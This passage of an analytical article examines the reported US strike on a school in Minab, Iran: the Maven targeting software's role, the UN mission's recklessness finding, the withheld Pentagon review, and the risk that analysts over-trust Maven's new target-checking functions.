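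The Pentagon similarly says of Maven in general that the software does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. The witnesses who warned Congress about relying on human approval at a hearing on 16 September disputed how much protection it gives. The headline of Oliverio's report sums up the critics' worry that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate.

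The Minab strike supports the witnesses' point about human approval. If Kaine is right, people approved the school as a target more than once without establishing what the building was. The strike gives less support to the complaint about speed. Some of the approvals came years before the war, when there was no rush, so slowing down the last few days might have achieved little unless someone had used the time to look at a new picture of the building.

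### What the investigators have and haven't said

In a report dated 14 September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, set up in 2022, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded the school was an intentional target. In the passages he quotes, the mission says that the US aimed at the building without verifying it properly, a failure "beyond mere negligence", and so acted recklessly. The conclusion about intent is therefore not a finding that the Americans knew they were attacking children.

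News accounts differ on which crime the mission named. Anzalone quotes "launching an indiscriminate attack", and EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The report may name both offences. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, so CNN's story of bypassed warnings, if accurate, would be important evidence of recklessness.

The mission can say much less about Maven. It wrote to the US government three times and got no reply. For the cause of the strike, it cited civil society organisations, which thought outdated intelligence and failed verification were the most likely explanation. Its report therefore adds legal weight to the public account but is not a separate source on what happened inside Central Command.

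The Pentagon's inquiry could be such a source. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) describes how it stalled. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a routine damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible. DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence in a third stage, but nobody had ordered it by early July. An official said an independent investigation, announced in March, was meant to replace that stage. The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. The official blamed the later delay on the need to look further into failures going back years.

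CNN's sources gave a less innocent explanation, and one said that Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports another source's claim that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's description of the damage to Iran's nuclear sites. Only a handful of officers could see what service members had told the investigators, although commanders who were still launching strikes might have learned from it. Zhang said the civilian protection centre's remaining staff could not investigate the case either.

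Members of Congress asked for the findings in July and again in October. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 15 October that officials intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report.

Several facts about the AI's role therefore remain secret:

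- what Maven displayed about the site, including the age of the evidence
- whether the software put the school on the first day's list or a planner picked it
- who reviewed the entry in the last two days, and for how long
- whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images

Albergotti's sources said such comparisons were available before the war, but that reviewers normally requested one only after noticing something odd. A reviewer who had only the old record would have had little reason to request one.

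### Turning Maven into a checker

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information, such as public websites, about civilian activity near targets, and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Palantir says the new functions look for factors "that would disqualify a target".

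With these changes, Maven checks targets as well as producing target lists. It would very probably have identified the school if it had checked the right material. Comparing an image from before 2013 with one from 2018 or later would have shown the new wall, the separate entrance and the playground. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a search of public sources could have found it too. The analyst's 2019 note would have been conclusive, but only if Maven could read the system that contained it.

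Minab was an easy case because the evidence had been visible to anyone for eight years. A harder case would be a clinic that moved into an old barracks last month, which may have no wall, sign or web page.

Suppose a command has 1,000 planned targets and 10 of them are wrong. The checker catches 8 of those 10 and also flags 5 per cent of the 990 correct ones, about 50. Analysts then have 58 files to examine closely. At half an hour each, that takes 29 hours, which three analysts could finish in a day. Examining the whole list would take 500 hours. This is one of the best arguments for AI in targeting, because the checker directs analysts' limited time to the files where it is most likely to prevent a mistake.

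The added checks depend on somebody acting on the flags. CNN's sources say that commanders at the start of the war had warnings and bypassed them, and commanders in the same hurry could bypass a new alert too. A flag would be harder to ignore if it kept a target off the list until a named officer had recorded why the target was still valid. The reported changes may include such a rule, but The Yeshiva World does not mention one.

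### When the checker finds nothing

In the same example, the checker raises no alert on 942 targets, of which 2 are wrong. An analyst who opens those files will find a wrong target about once in 470, and will be strongly tempted to stop opening them. If the analyst treats the lack of an alert as clearance, each wrong target that gets through is an omission error. Some Central Command staff reportedly made this mistake before Maven had these functions, and they have more reason to make it now.

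That is not always worse than having no checker. Say that analysts working alone would catch 4 of the 10 wrong targets:

| How the command checks its list (illustrative) | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 6 |
| Good checker, analysts still examine every file | about 1 |
| Good checker, analysts examine only flagged files | 2 |
| Poor checker, analysts examine only flagged files | 8 |

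The good checker catches 8 of the 10 mistakes and the poor one catches 2. Even if analysts stop looking for mistakes themselves, fewer remain with the good checker than when the analysts work without it. A checker does harm only where it catches fewer mistakes than the human checking it replaces. The same software could be good in a city with recent imagery and thousands of public listings, and poor in a rural district with neither. Analysts who came to trust it in the city would probably trust it in the rural district too.

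The message "No inconsistencies found" might mean that the checker compared an image from last week with six public sources. It might also mean that the newest image it had was from 2013 and it found no public sources, so it checked almost nothing. An analyst could quickly tell which if the display gave the date of the newest image and the number of sources.

An enemy can fake open sources. If a fake web page for a kindergarten is enough to get a missile depot removed from the target list, somebody will make one. A person therefore has to check each flag to avoid dismissing a real school or protecting a fake one. Dismissing a real school is the worse error, because a command can later strike a depot it wrongly spared.

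### A correction that may not travel

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases by itself. This limit makes sense because the software's mistakes would otherwise spread to every command that used the data. For example, it could record a fake kindergarten as a real one.

The limit also leaves in place the fault that let the school stay on the list. In 2019 an analyst identified the building correctly but recorded this somewhere that did not feed the main database. Today Maven could flag a similar building and an analyst could drop it from that day's list. Unless someone also corrects the main database, the building will still be there when planners generate the next list, or when another office uses the data without Maven. The new check may catch it again, but a command would be relying on the software to find an error that someone should already have corrected.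 A simple remedy is to make someone responsible for resolving each confirmed flag in the main database by a deadline, and to count how many are overdue.

The Yeshiva World gives no figures for how many wrong entries the new checks catch or how many false alarms they raise, and says that some defence officials and outside experts still fear deadly errors from old intelligence. A command could measure the checks' catches and false alarms by testing Maven on 2015 target records for a few hundred buildings, some of which have since become schools, clinics or homes. Maven would have only the material available on a chosen later date. Analysts would then review every file, including those Maven did not flag, to test whether they had stopped looking for errors themselves. The Minab file should not count towards the score, because the engineers knew the answer when they built the checks.
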